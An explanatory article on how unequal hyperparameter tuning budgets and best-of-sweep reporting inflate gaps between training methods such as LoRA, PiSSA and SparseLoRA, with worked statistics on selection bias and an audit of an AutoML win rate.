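# Hyperparameter tuning budgets and best-of-sweep reporting in comparisons of training methods

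## Hyperparameters, sweeps and the three training methods

Before a neural network can learn its weights from data, whoever trains it has to choose settings such as the size of each update step, the number of examples per step, and the number of passes through the data. Researchers call these settings hyperparameters, and a model's final score can depend on them as heavily as on the training method. This makes it hard to tell whether a new method beats an existing one (the baseline). Researchers usually try many settings for each method, which they call hyperparameter tuning, and publish the highest score they found. If the new method got more tries than the baseline, or its inventors had a better idea of which settings to try, part of the published gap comes from better tuning rather than from the method.

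A typical comparison comes from *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024), which proposed a change to LoRA, a popular way of adapting a large language model with little compute. LoRA leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains pairs of small matrices, adding the product of each pair to the weight matrix it modifies. One matrix in each pair starts at random values and the other at zero. PiSSA differs only in starting both from the dominant components of that weight matrix. Meng and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA 2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

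| Method | Weights trained (millions) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6,738 | 49.05 |
| LoRA (baseline) | 320 | 42.30 |
| PiSSA (new) | 320 | 53.07 |

PiSSA wins by 10.77 points, 53.07 to 42.30, and also beats full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The table doesn't show whether each score is from one run, an average of several, or the best of fifty. According to the description of the experiments, both methods used the same settings, following an earlier project called Alpaca, with a learning rate (the step size) of 2×10⁻⁵, 128 examples per step and one pass over the data. So neither method got more tries than the other, but the comparison is fair only if that learning rate suits both equally well.

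It probably didn't. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained LLaMA 2-7B with LoRA, PiSSA and three other variants, and searched for a good learning rate separately for each. On mathematics all five methods then peaked within 0.43 points of one another. (Their score averages GSM8K with a second test, MATH, so the yardstick is not quite the same.) Their figures for a smaller model, Google's Gemma-3-1B, show what happened in more detail. These are accuracies in per cent at 128 examples per step:

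| Learning rate | 2×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁴ | 3.6×10⁻⁴ | 1.1×10⁻³ | 3.6×10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 6.95 | 15.92 | 18.58 | 20.32 | 0.09 |
| PiSSA | 11.80 | 19.61 | 20.65 | 16.91 | 6.28 |

PiSSA leads by almost five points at the learning rate Meng and colleagues used, but trails by more than three at 1.1×10⁻³. With each method at its best learning rate, the gap is a third of a point.

### Configurations, trials and sweeps

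A hyperparameter is anything the researcher fixes before training, unlike a weight, which training changes. A configuration is one complete choice of values for all of a method's hyperparameters. A trial is one training run with one configuration, scored once, and a sweep is a set of trials over different configurations of one method. For the Gemma experiment, Lee and colleagues crossed twelve learning rates with three batch sizes, giving 36 configurations per method. They ran each configuration three times, so every method got 108 trials.

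A grid search runs every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter, so the number of runs multiplies with each hyperparameter added. *Hyperparameter Optimization of Constraint Programming Solvers* (2026) gives the example of three hyperparameters with ten values each, which need 1,000 runs. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) estimated that a grid of five values for each of six hyperparameters would take nearly 8,000 trials, though the correct number is 15,625 (5^6). An automatic tuner had found their best setting in about 1,500 trials.

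Random search draws each configuration at random from ranges that the researcher sets. It usually does better than a grid when only a few of the hyperparameters matter much, because it tries more values of each one. With 60 trials and six hyperparameters, a grid can test only about two values of each, since the sixth root of 60 is about 2, while random search can test 60 different learning rates. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through this example and credits the argument to Bergstra and Bengio (2012). Researchers normally draw learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so that a value between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ is as likely as one between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

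The tuning budget is the limit on a method's sweep, measured in trials, computing time or evaluations. A grid search ends when it has tried every combination, but random search has no natural end. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes that the user therefore has to set the budget for random search explicitly.

Two trials of the same configuration rarely give the same score, because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of new matrices and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. The effect of changing the seed varies across a sweep. At LoRA's best learning rate in the table above, the three runs had a standard deviation of 0.28 points. For DoRA, another LoRA variant, three runs at 2×10⁻³ averaged 12.86 points with a standard deviation of 10.03, because the learning rate was close to the point where training collapses. Fixing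 the seed does not remove all of this noise. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models, repeats with the same seed varied almost as much as repeats with new seeds, because the graphics processor does not always perform its additions in the same order.

Melis and colleagues split Enwik8, a text of 100 million characters, in the usual way. The model learned its weights from the first 90 million characters, the training set. They scored every trial on a validation set of 5 million characters to choose a winner, then scored the winner on a test set of the remaining 5 million. The separation matters because the highest score in a sweep exceeds the average for two reasons. The winning configuration may really be better, and this search gain persists on a retest. It may also have had a lucky run, which produces a selection bias that does not persist.

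Researchers can also select the best result within a single trial. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model on GSM8K by a method that only sets some weights to zero. The model scored 83.55, against 83.24 with full fine-tuning. Each figure is the best validation accuracy among checkpoints saved during training, with a check every 25 steps, so the 0.31-point lead is a difference between two maxima. Lu and colleagues conclude only that their method matches full fine-tuning, which is about as much as a lead of that size can support.

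### What each training method adds to the search

**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further to reproduce example answers. At each position in an example answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The main hyperparameters are the learning rate, the batch size (examples per step) and the number of epochs (passes over the data). If the learning rate is too low, the model learns less than it could in the available steps. If it is too high, training diverges, as in the last column for LoRA above. The best value of one setting can depend on the others, so tuning them one at a time can miss the best combination. In the Gemma experiment, LoRA's best learning rate rose with batch size, from 2×10⁻⁴ at 16 to 6.3×10⁻⁴ at 64 and 1.1×10⁻³ at 128.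 In control problems, such as steering a robot, the same idea is called behaviour cloning, and the model imitates recorded actions instead of recorded text.

**Offline reinforcement learning** also starts from records, but they include rewards, and the aim is to earn more reward than whoever produced them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the reward and adjusts. An offline agent cannot act during training, so it has to estimate from the records how much reward each possible action would bring. For actions that are rare in the records, these estimates can be far too high, and there is no new experience to correct them. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to pick overestimated ones. The usual remedy is to penalise actions outside the data. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers their estimated value. The strength of the penalty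 is another hyperparameter, in addition to learning rate, batch size and training length, and it needs careful tuning. A very strong penalty makes the method close to behaviour cloning, while with a very weak one the overestimates return. The best value depends on how good and how varied the recorded behaviour is.

**Preference optimisation** trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person (or another model) has marked one of the two as better. The standard method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss is

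$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log R(y_w) - \log R(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } R(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training began. The ratio R(y) is then the factor by which the probability of an answer y has changed since the start. The loss subtracts log R(y_l) from log R(y_w) and multiplies the difference by β. The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the model's predicted probability that the person would choose as they did. Training pushes that probability towards 1, averaged over all pairs.

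The new hyperparameter is β, and a low value moves the model much further from its reference than a high one does. For the predicted probability to reach 0.9, the expression inside σ must equal the logarithm of 9. The ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's must then have grown, relative to the reference model, by a factor of 9 to the power 1/β. That factor is 81 at β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1. Because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, the larger factor comes to about 25% per token when spread over a hundred tokens. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective in which β is the weight on a penalty for departing from the reference model, so it plays much the same role as the penalty in offline reinforcement learning.

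The original DPO paper lists the lack of significant hyperparameter tuning among the method's advantages. Its default settings were β = 0.1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 64, but it used β = 0.5 for summarisation. DPO's successors often add hyperparameters of their own. For instance, SimPO drops the reference model and adds a target margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the rejected one, according to the survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

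### The re-evaluations of 2018

The complaint that published gaps between methods reflect differences in tuning goes back to three papers that came out in 2017 and reached conferences in 2018, each about a different field. Melis and colleagues compared language models on a standard text, the Penn Treebank, using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. A newer design, the recurrent highway network, had a published perplexity of 65.4, against 69.0 for a slightly larger LSTM, a design from 1997. After heavy automatic tuning of both, the LSTM reached 58.3 and the newer network 62.2. Melis and colleagues thought the LSTM most likely improved more because the inventors of the newer network had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they called nearly unavoidable. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven kinds of image generator,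 trying 100 random configurations of each on each of four data sets and retraining the winners with 50 seeds. No method was best on all four data sets, and WGAN GP was the best of the seven on photographs of faces but the worst on handwritten digits. With enough budget, a "bad" method could beat a "good" one that had less, and Lucic and colleagues called it meaningless to report only the best score. In reinforcement learning, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran one configuration ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two averages differed so much that a significance test would have indicated two different methods. They also ran three published implementations of a single algorithm, TRPO, on a simulated running task with the same hyperparameters, and got average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205.

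### Peak, budget or default

"Which method is better?" can mean at least three things. It can mean which method scores highest when each has had all the tuning it can use. It can mean which scores highest after a given amount of tuning, such as ten trials. Or it can mean which does best at default settings, for someone who intends to train once.

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019), Teja S, Mai and colleagues distinguish the best score an optimiser can reach from the score it is likely to reach on a limited tuning budget. Their subject is optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates, but the argument also applies to training methods. If two optimisers each have one hyperparameter, one may reach the better score but only within a narrow band of values, while the other peaks lower but gives a decent result at almost any value.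 The first wins with unlimited trials, but the second probably wins with only a few. Teja S and colleagues therefore report the expected best score at a given budget, which they estimate by repeatedly drawing that many trials from a large library of random trials, keeping the best from each draw, and averaging the results. They also treat the ranges the trials come from as part of the optimiser, and think its designers should prescribe them.

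Defaults also show how much a method depends on tuning. Teja S and colleagues cite a measure of this by Probst and colleagues, the difference between a method's score at a reference configuration and its best possible score on each data set. They object that the measure ignores how good the scores are, so a method that is equally bad at every setting would look ideal.

Lee and colleagues' Gemma scores are enough to work out all three answers for LoRA and PiSSA. The figures below are based on all twelve learning rates at batch size 128, with each three-run average counted as the score of one trial. A researcher with a budget of one or three trials is assumed to pick that many different rates at random.

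| Comparison | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited default, 2×10⁻⁵ | 6.95 | 11.80 |
| Expected best of 1 trial | 11.55 | 14.01 |
| Expected best of 3 trials | 17.64 | 18.64 |
| Peak, all 12 rates tried | 20.32 | 20.65 |

PiSSA's lead shrinks from nearly five points to one and then to a third of a point as the tuning budget grows, and that last gap is about the size of the variation between seeds. The ten-point gap that Meng and colleagues reported on LLaMA 2-7B is therefore best read as a comparison at default settings. PiSSA does seem easier to tune than LoRA here, which is useful to a researcher who can do only three runs. But even that depends on the range searched, since a search only between 6.3×10⁻⁴ and 2×10⁻³ would have found LoRA ahead at every budget.

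## How the best of a sweep overstates a score, and when it widens a gap

PiSSA's lead over LoRA on Gemma shrank as the sweep included more learning rates, although neither method had changed. We can estimate how much of a published gap the search alone can produce by calculating how far apart the best runs of two equally good methods would be.

### What the best of n trials adds

Suppose a trial's score has three parts:

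$$\text{score} = \mu + c + s$$

Here μ is the method's average score over all the configurations the researcher might draw. The configuration effect c is how far one configuration's long-run average score lies above or below μ, and its standard deviation across configurations is σc. The term s is chance variation from the seed and from which questions are in the validation set, and its standard deviation is σs. If c and s are independent, the total standard deviation σ satisfies σ² = σc² + σs².

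The best of n trials is below some value x only if all n trials are below x. If one trial has probability F(x) of that, n independent trials have probability F(x)ⁿ. This fixes the whole distribution of the best score, as Ben-Haim (2019) shows in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. When the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the best of n exceeds the average μ by m(n)·σ on average, where

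$$m(n) = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{\,n-1}\,dz$$

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. The integral gives 0 for a single trial, 0.56 for two, and then 1.16, 1.54, 1.87, 2.25 and 2.51 for 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The bonus therefore grows quickly over the first few trials and slowly afterwards.

Many papers approximate m(n) as √(2 ln n). Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that this is accurate only for large n. At n = 4 the approximation gives 1.67, while m(n) is 1.03, and even at n = 100 it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51.

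Scores in a real sweep don't follow a normal curve exactly. A normal curve fitted to LoRA's expected best of one and of three trials on Gemma would put its best of twelve at about 23.3, but its actual peak was 20.32. Accuracy can't rise much above what the best learning rate gives, while rates that make training collapse lower the average and widen the spread. The formula therefore tends to overstate the gain from a long search over a range with a clear peak. Once a search is near that peak, further trials add little except more chances of a lucky run. A researcher who has every score from a sweep can estimate the expected best score from the data without assuming a normal curve, using one of the estimators that Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compare in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*.

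### Splitting the bonus into search gain and luck

How much of the winner's advantage would survive a retest? Under the normal model, a trial that scores some distance above average owes, on average, a share σc²/σ² of that distance to its configuration and the remaining σs²/σ² to chance. Since the winner is m(n)·σ above average, the two parts are

$$\text{search gain} = m(n)\,\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{selection bias} = m(n)\,\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma}$$

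Animal breeders have used the same arithmetic since the 1930s. A farmer who breeds from the heaviest cattle gets offspring that are heavier than average, though by less than their parents, because some of the parents' weight came from good feeding and luck.

The table below uses σc = 1.2 points and σs = 0.9 points, so σ = 1.5 points and 64% of the bonus is search gain.

| Trials | Best score above average | Search gain | Selection bias |
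|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 1.48 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 2.80 | 1.79 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 3.37 | 2.16 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 3.76 | 2.41 | 1.35 |

If two identical methods have these spreads, and one gets 50 trials while the other gets 5, the reported gap will average 1.63 points in favour of the method with more trials. Retraining both winners with new seeds and testing them on new data removes the 0.59 points that were due to luck and leaves 1.04. The remaining gap is a real difference between the two models, but it comes from the extra 45 trials. If the second method also got 50 trials, the expected gap would be zero.

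Hu and Tang derive the same split for a different kind of search, in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best. To test it, they had Qwen models write four rewrites at a time and scored each on 600 questions. They chose the best of the four on some of the questions and measured its advantage again on the rest. Across nine settings, the share of the advantage that remained differed from the predicted share by 0.034 on average when the prediction used the measured distribution of effects, and by 0.064 when it used a normal curve. When they chose the winner on only 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of its advantage remained. These results support the formula reasonably well, though they come from rewriting instructions, not from training.

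Decision analysts call the luck part the optimizer's curse, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). Smith and Winkler consider a manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate. If three projects are all worth zero and their estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen project's estimate averages 0.85, which is m(3).

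The result does not depend on the normal curve, and Ben-Haim gives a short proof. The winner is the project with the highest estimate, and the champion is the project that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the champion's, and the winner's true value is at most the champion's. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the champion's estimate does. The champion's estimate equals its true value on average, because nobody chose the champion by its estimate, so the winner's estimate must on average be at least as high as its true value.

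Real differences between the options reduce the curse, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, their 2006 paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 because of a fault in the simulation. The disappointment is that large even though the manager picks the right project 73% of the time at that separation. Similarly, a researcher can find the best configuration in a sweep and still report a score that is too high.

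### When the gap between two methods widens

An unequal number of trials is the simplest cause of a wider gap. It matters most when the baseline gets very few trials, because m(n) rises fastest at small n. With the spreads in the table, a baseline run once at a random configuration trails an identical method with 50 trials by 3.37 points, while a baseline with 20 trials trails it by 0.57.

Win rates exaggerate the effect further. Suppose two identical methods are compared on many tasks, and one gets 50 trials per task while the other gets 5. Any of the 55 trials is equally likely to score highest, so the method with 50 trials wins 50/55 of the tasks, or 91%. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the trials are independent draws from the same one. Even a method with only twice as many trials as the other wins 67% of the tasks.

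Giving each method the same number of trials does not make a comparison fair if their scores differ in spread. At 20 trials each, a method with σ = 3 gains 5.6 points from its sweep and a method with σ = 1 gains 1.9, which shifts the gap by 3.7 points in favor of the first. The larger spread may come from a more sensitive method, a wider search range or noisier training. Most of the advantage may remain on a retest in the first two cases, but none of it does if the cause is noisier training. A wide range also usually includes more bad settings, which lowers the average and can offset the gain from the larger spread. If the method with σ = 3 averages 70 and the other averages 72, the first trails with three trials, is roughly level with four, and leads by 1.7 points with twenty.

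A researcher can also choose the best run separately on each task for one method while using a single configuration everywhere for the other. Suppose two identical methods are each tuned over 50 configurations on nine tasks, with the same spreads as before, and a good configuration is equally good on every task. Choosing separately on each task gives a bonus of 3.37 points, as in the table. Choosing the configuration with the best average gives 2.78, because luck largely averages out across the tasks before the choice is made. The method with separate choices therefore looks 0.59 points better. On a retest it is 0.46 points worse, because choosing on nine tasks finds better configurations than choosing on one. If the best configuration differs from task to task, separate tuning helps, but then both methods should have it.

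Publication can add another filter. Hu and Tang consider a change that truly lowers a score by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. If someone keeps the change only when a lucky measurement makes it appear to help, the measured effect in the kept cases is too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. Researchers apply much the same rule when they write up a new method only if its best run beats the baseline.

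The bonuses cancel when both methods have the same number of trials, the same total spread and the same rule for choosing a winner. The reported gap then equals, on average, the gap between the methods' average scores, but it may change when the winners are retrained. Suppose one method has σc = 1.2 and σs = 0.9, and the other has σc = 0.9 and σs = 1.2. Both have σ = 1.5, so if their average scores are equal, their best-of-20 scores tie on average. After retraining, the first method is ahead by an average of 0.78 points because more of its bonus was search gain.

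Averaging over more tasks does not remove this bonus. When identical methods get 50 and 5 trials, the reported gap on a single task averages 1.63 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Over 25 tasks, the average gap is still 1.63, with a standard error of 0.24. That is nearly seven standard errors from zero, so a significance test would show a highly significant difference between identical methods. The random variation averages out across tasks, but the bonus from extra trials favors the same method on every task.

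### Bias in published evaluations

The most influential study of this problem in machine learning is Cawley and Talbot (2010), *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. One experiment used kernel ridge regression, a classifier that labels a new example by its similarity to the training examples, on thirteen small data sets. They tuned its hyperparameters on all the data and then measured its error by cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation). Compared with tuning afresh inside each round, this understated the error on all thirteen data sets, by 1.19 percentage points on one breast cancer data set. Three carefully tuned classifiers were within 0.22 points of one another on the same data, so the bias was about five times the difference a researcher would be trying to measure.

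The bias also varied between methods. An established shortcut was to tune on the first five of a hundred random splits of the data and use the median settings for all hundred. On a heart disease data set, this overstated the performance of kernel ridge regression by 1.01 points and that of a Gaussian process classifier by 0.27. The difference in bias was statistically significant on five of the thirteen data sets, always in favour of kernel ridge regression. When Cawley and Talbot used the shortcut for kernel ridge regression and careful tuning for two other methods, kernel ridge regression performed significantly better over the thirteen data sets. But when they tuned all three carefully, the methods performed almost equally well. They also found that the shortcut helped a method most when its tuning was least reliable.

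Their results show a weakness in the formula, under which more searching never lowers the winner's expected score on a retest. In a simulation with 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each, the cross-validation error kept falling as tuning went on, but the true error fell for only 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise. In another test they gave kernel ridge regression a separate scale for each input feature. The simpler version, with one scale for all features, is a special case of this one, so the richer version's best possible score cannot be worse. Yet the richer version was significantly better on only one of the thirteen data sets and significantly worse on most. On the heart data, the tuning criterion improved from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) while the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. Part of the explanation is that the formula assumes the same amount of noise for every configuration.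 If some configurations are noisier than others, a longer search is more likely to pick them.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs, mostly random searches and grids. Among runs in which tuning had improved the test score at some point, about 60% ended with a configuration that was as good on test data as any earlier leader of the search. About 10% ended with one that was worse than the default or the first configuration. This almost never happened in one collection, but it happened in more than 15% of the runs in two others. The search gain in the formula is an average, and the gain from a single small sweep can be far from it.

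### An audit of an inflated win rate

In *Winning by Peeking*, published in August 2026, Zhang and Zhao audited their own program, Orcetra, which takes a table of data and a time limit, tries many models and settings, and returns the best. They had compared it with two established programs of this kind, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public data sets with a budget of 60 seconds each. Orcetra won on 57.1% of the data sets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, and the rest were ties. If Orcetra and FLAML were equally good, the chance of a head-to-head record this lopsided would be 9.5×10⁻⁴⁶.

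The comparison had two main faults. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test set and reported the highest score, while its rivals chose candidates using training data and used the test set once. Orcetra also checked the clock only before starting a new candidate and never stopped one that was running. Its median time was 120 seconds, against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Four data sets ran at once on the same machine, and every program requested all the processor cores. Under that load, the rivals tried fewer candidates, but Orcetra took longer.

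Zhang and Zhao then reran 143 of the data sets. This time Orcetra chose its winner on a separate validation set, an outside process enforced the deadline, and each program got an equal share of the machine.

| Wins on the 143 data sets (%) | Orcetra | AutoGluon | FLAML | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 59.4 | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Corrected comparison | 34.3 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 10.5 |

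Orcetra now beat FLAML on 73 data sets and lost to it on 62. It beat AutoGluon on 68 and lost on 62. Neither result is distinguishable from chance.

To separate the faults, Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches in different ways on 104 of the data sets. Orcetra won on 37.5% of them when it reported its best test score and on 32.7% when it chose its model on the validation set instead, with everything else the same. Choosing on the test set therefore accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the 25-point drop. Retraining the chosen model on the validation data as well, which the rivals' results already included, brought Orcetra back up to 40.4%. They attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal computing time. FLAML, which the crowded machine had hurt most, more than doubled its share of wins.

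That attribution is plausible, but Zhang and Zhao reached it by elimination and did not run a version that changed only the time. One of their own results doesn't fit it well. In an earlier 30-second comparison, which ran one data set at a time, Orcetra and FLAML used almost the same median time, and Orcetra still won 78.4% of the data sets. Zhang and Zhao attribute that margin to test-set selection, but an effect of around five points can't account for it, so some of the original advantage remains unexplained.

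### Shared test questions and the upper bound

Before the rerun, Zhang and Zhao had estimated the selection bias with the shorthand formula σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard error of a test score and n is the number of candidates. They assumed 40 candidates, and a typical test set had 6,000 rows, which gives a standard error of 0.56 points for an accuracy near 75%. Applied to each data set, the formula gave a bias of about 1.30 points. They then measured the bias as the difference between the best test score so far and the test score of the candidate that the validation set would have picked. It was 0.11 points after two candidates, 0.13 after ten and 0.27 after eighty, and this last figure is about a fifth of the estimate.

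Part of the discrepancy comes from the shorthand, which gives m(40) as 2.72. The exact value is 2.16, which lowers 1.30 to about 1.03. The formula also measures from the average candidate, while the experiment measured from one that was already good. But the main reason, according to Zhang and Zhao, is that all the candidates are scored on the same test rows. If those rows happen to be easy, every score goes up together and no candidate gains on another.

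Smith and Winkler had made this point with two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chosen one is too high on average. If the errors always agree, both are too high half the time and both too low half the time, so the bias is zero. In between, suppose that a share λ of the error variance is common to all the candidates. For equally good candidates with normal errors of standard deviation σ, the bias is then

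$$m(n)\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\lambda}$$

which is the form that *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives for model selection. With λ = 0.75, for example, the bias is half what independent errors would produce. This makes σ√(2 ln n) an upper bound. A gap smaller than the bound is open to doubt, and a gap well above it is unlikely to be selection bias from the test questions.

A small bias can still decide a comparison. On two thirds of the classification data sets, the candidate with the best validation score also had the best test score, so selecting on test scores gained Orcetra nothing. On the others, the gain was as high as 3.25 points. Orcetra's median lead over the better of its two rivals had been only 0.10 points, so an average bias of 0.27 points was enough to turn narrow losses into wins.

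The shorthand also assumes that the noise is roughly normal. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved how large the bias can be with noise of any shape, and checked every theorem by computer. For n equally noisy candidates, with a standard deviation of σ each, their results come to:

| How the candidates' errors are related | Largest possible bias | At n = 8 | At n = 50 |
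|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | σ√((n−1)/2) | 1.87σ | 4.95σ |
| No two negatively correlated | σ(n−1)/√n | 2.47σ | 6.93σ |
| Any relation at all | σ√(n−1) | 2.65σ | 7.00σ |
| For comparison: independent and normal, m(n)σ | | 1.42σ | 2.25σ |

The limit for correlated errors is higher than the limit for independent ones, but this does not contradict the argument that sharing test questions helps. Both limits describe the worst possible noise, and ordinary test scores come nowhere near it. At n = 50, the limits are two to three times what normally distributed noise produces, so they are a poor guide to how much a long sweep will overstate a score.

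Viakhirev and colleagues also measured the bias directly. They ran one 7-billion-weight language model with eight combinations of prompt and sampling settings on thousands of questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Then they repeatedly drew 64 questions at random and reported the best of the eight scores. The reported score was too high by 3.09 points when all eight combinations answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.87 points when each answered its own 8 questions. The limit for correlated errors was 14.86 points in the shared case, almost five times the actual bias. Across all their experiments, the bias with separate questions was a median of 4.85 times the bias with shared questions, for the same total number of questions.

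Most of that difference arises because 64 questions measure a model more precisely than 8 do. Using an eighth as many questions multiplies the noise by √8, or about 2.8. In the MMLU-Pro case, the largest of the eight errors averaged 5.15 points with shared questions and 24.07 with separate ones, a factor of 4.7. The remaining factor of roughly 1.7 comes from the cancelling of shared errors.

Neither the audit nor these experiments covers the luck of training. Viakhirev and colleagues never retrained a candidate, and they warn that their measurements leave out this source of noise. Using a shared test set does not cancel the differences between seeds. Their data give a rough idea of the size of those differences. They trained sixteen copies of a small classifier of handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and accuracy on the full set of 997 images differed by up to 2.4 points. They count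 these as real differences between models, but for someone comparing training methods they are luck, because a new seed would not reproduce them.

The noise in σs therefore has two parts, and σ√(2 ln n) is not an upper bound for the training part when σ is the test set's standard error. LoRA's standard deviation at its best learning rate on Gemma was 0.28 points, so reporting the best of twenty runs of that one configuration would add about 1.87 × 0.28, or half a point, from the seeds alone. That is more than PiSSA's lead over LoRA when both were at their peaks.

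## Supervised fine-tuning as an under-tuned baseline

Papers that propose a new way to fine-tune a language model usually use plain supervised fine-tuning as the baseline, and usually give it the fewest trials. *SparseLoRA* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a small sweep that suggests how much this can matter, even when two methods are practically equal.

SparseLoRA speeds up LoRA, a form of supervised fine-tuning that freezes a model's original weights and trains only pairs of small matrices, whose width, called the rank, is a hyperparameter. Most of LoRA's computing time still goes into multiplying by the frozen weights, so SparseLoRA skips the parts of them that matter least for the current input and trains up to 1.6 times as fast. Khaki and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Math10K, a collection of school word problems, at six learning rates. The scores are percentage accuracies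 averaged over three tests.

| Learning rate | 3×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁵ | 9.5×10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁴ | 9.5×10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 78.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 78.1 |
| SparseLoRA | 78.8 | 79.3 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 77.3 |

If a researcher had left LoRA at a default learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵ and tuned only the new method, SparseLoRA, the published result would have been a 1.7-point win for SparseLoRA, 80.0 to 78.3. With both methods tuned, SparseLoRA loses by 0.2 points, 80.0 to 80.2. With only LoRA tuned, it would have lost by 1.4 points. A default of 3×10⁻⁵ is realistic, since Meng and colleagues inherited a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ for their comparison of PiSSA with LoRA.

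Both methods average 79.13 over the six learning rates. So about half of the 1.7 points comes from searching for SparseLoRA's best rate, and the other half from a default rate that happens to suit LoRA badly. A less careful group could have published the 1.7 points as a win for SparseLoRA from the same runs, but Khaki and colleagues swept both methods to rule out this kind of bias, and they claim that SparseLoRA is faster, not that it is more accurate.

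### Inherited settings and copied scores

Supervised fine-tuning is so familiar that its hyperparameters seem settled. A researcher who needs a baseline can take the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs from an earlier paper, often one that used a different model, and use the available compute to tune the new method, whose good settings nobody knows yet. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but it gives the baseline only one trial.

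Researchers sometimes copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper instead of running it themselves. Scores for the same method can vary even within one group. Khaki and colleagues list 3×10⁻⁴ as their learning rate for Math10K and report 81.0 for LoRA in their main comparison, but LoRA scored 80.0 at that rate in their sweep. A score copied from another group, with different software and hardware, could easily be off by as much.

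To check how common inherited settings are, Lee and colleagues collected 64 papers that proposed an improvement on LoRA and used plain LoRA as a baseline. Of these, 54 had appeared at conferences or in journals, and 10 were recent or widely cited preprints. They counted the learning rate as tuned only if a paper ran the LoRA baseline with at least three values of it. By that standard, 46 of the 64 papers did not tune it. Only one paper varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank.

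The 46 include a few papers that tried two values. For example, the paper on LoRA-GA, a method that sets LoRA's starting matrices from the gradient of the first training step, tested 1×10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁵. The audit also counts groups that tuned their baseline without reporting it as not having tuned. But many of the groups that did report tuning gave only their best result, so readers can't tell whether the range reached LoRA's peak. Some had tuned only on small models of an older type, and Lee and colleagues left those experiments out. The exact number is therefore open to argument, but careful baselines could be the norm in this field only if a lot of tuning went unreported.

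### Nine LoRA variants at their own best learning rates

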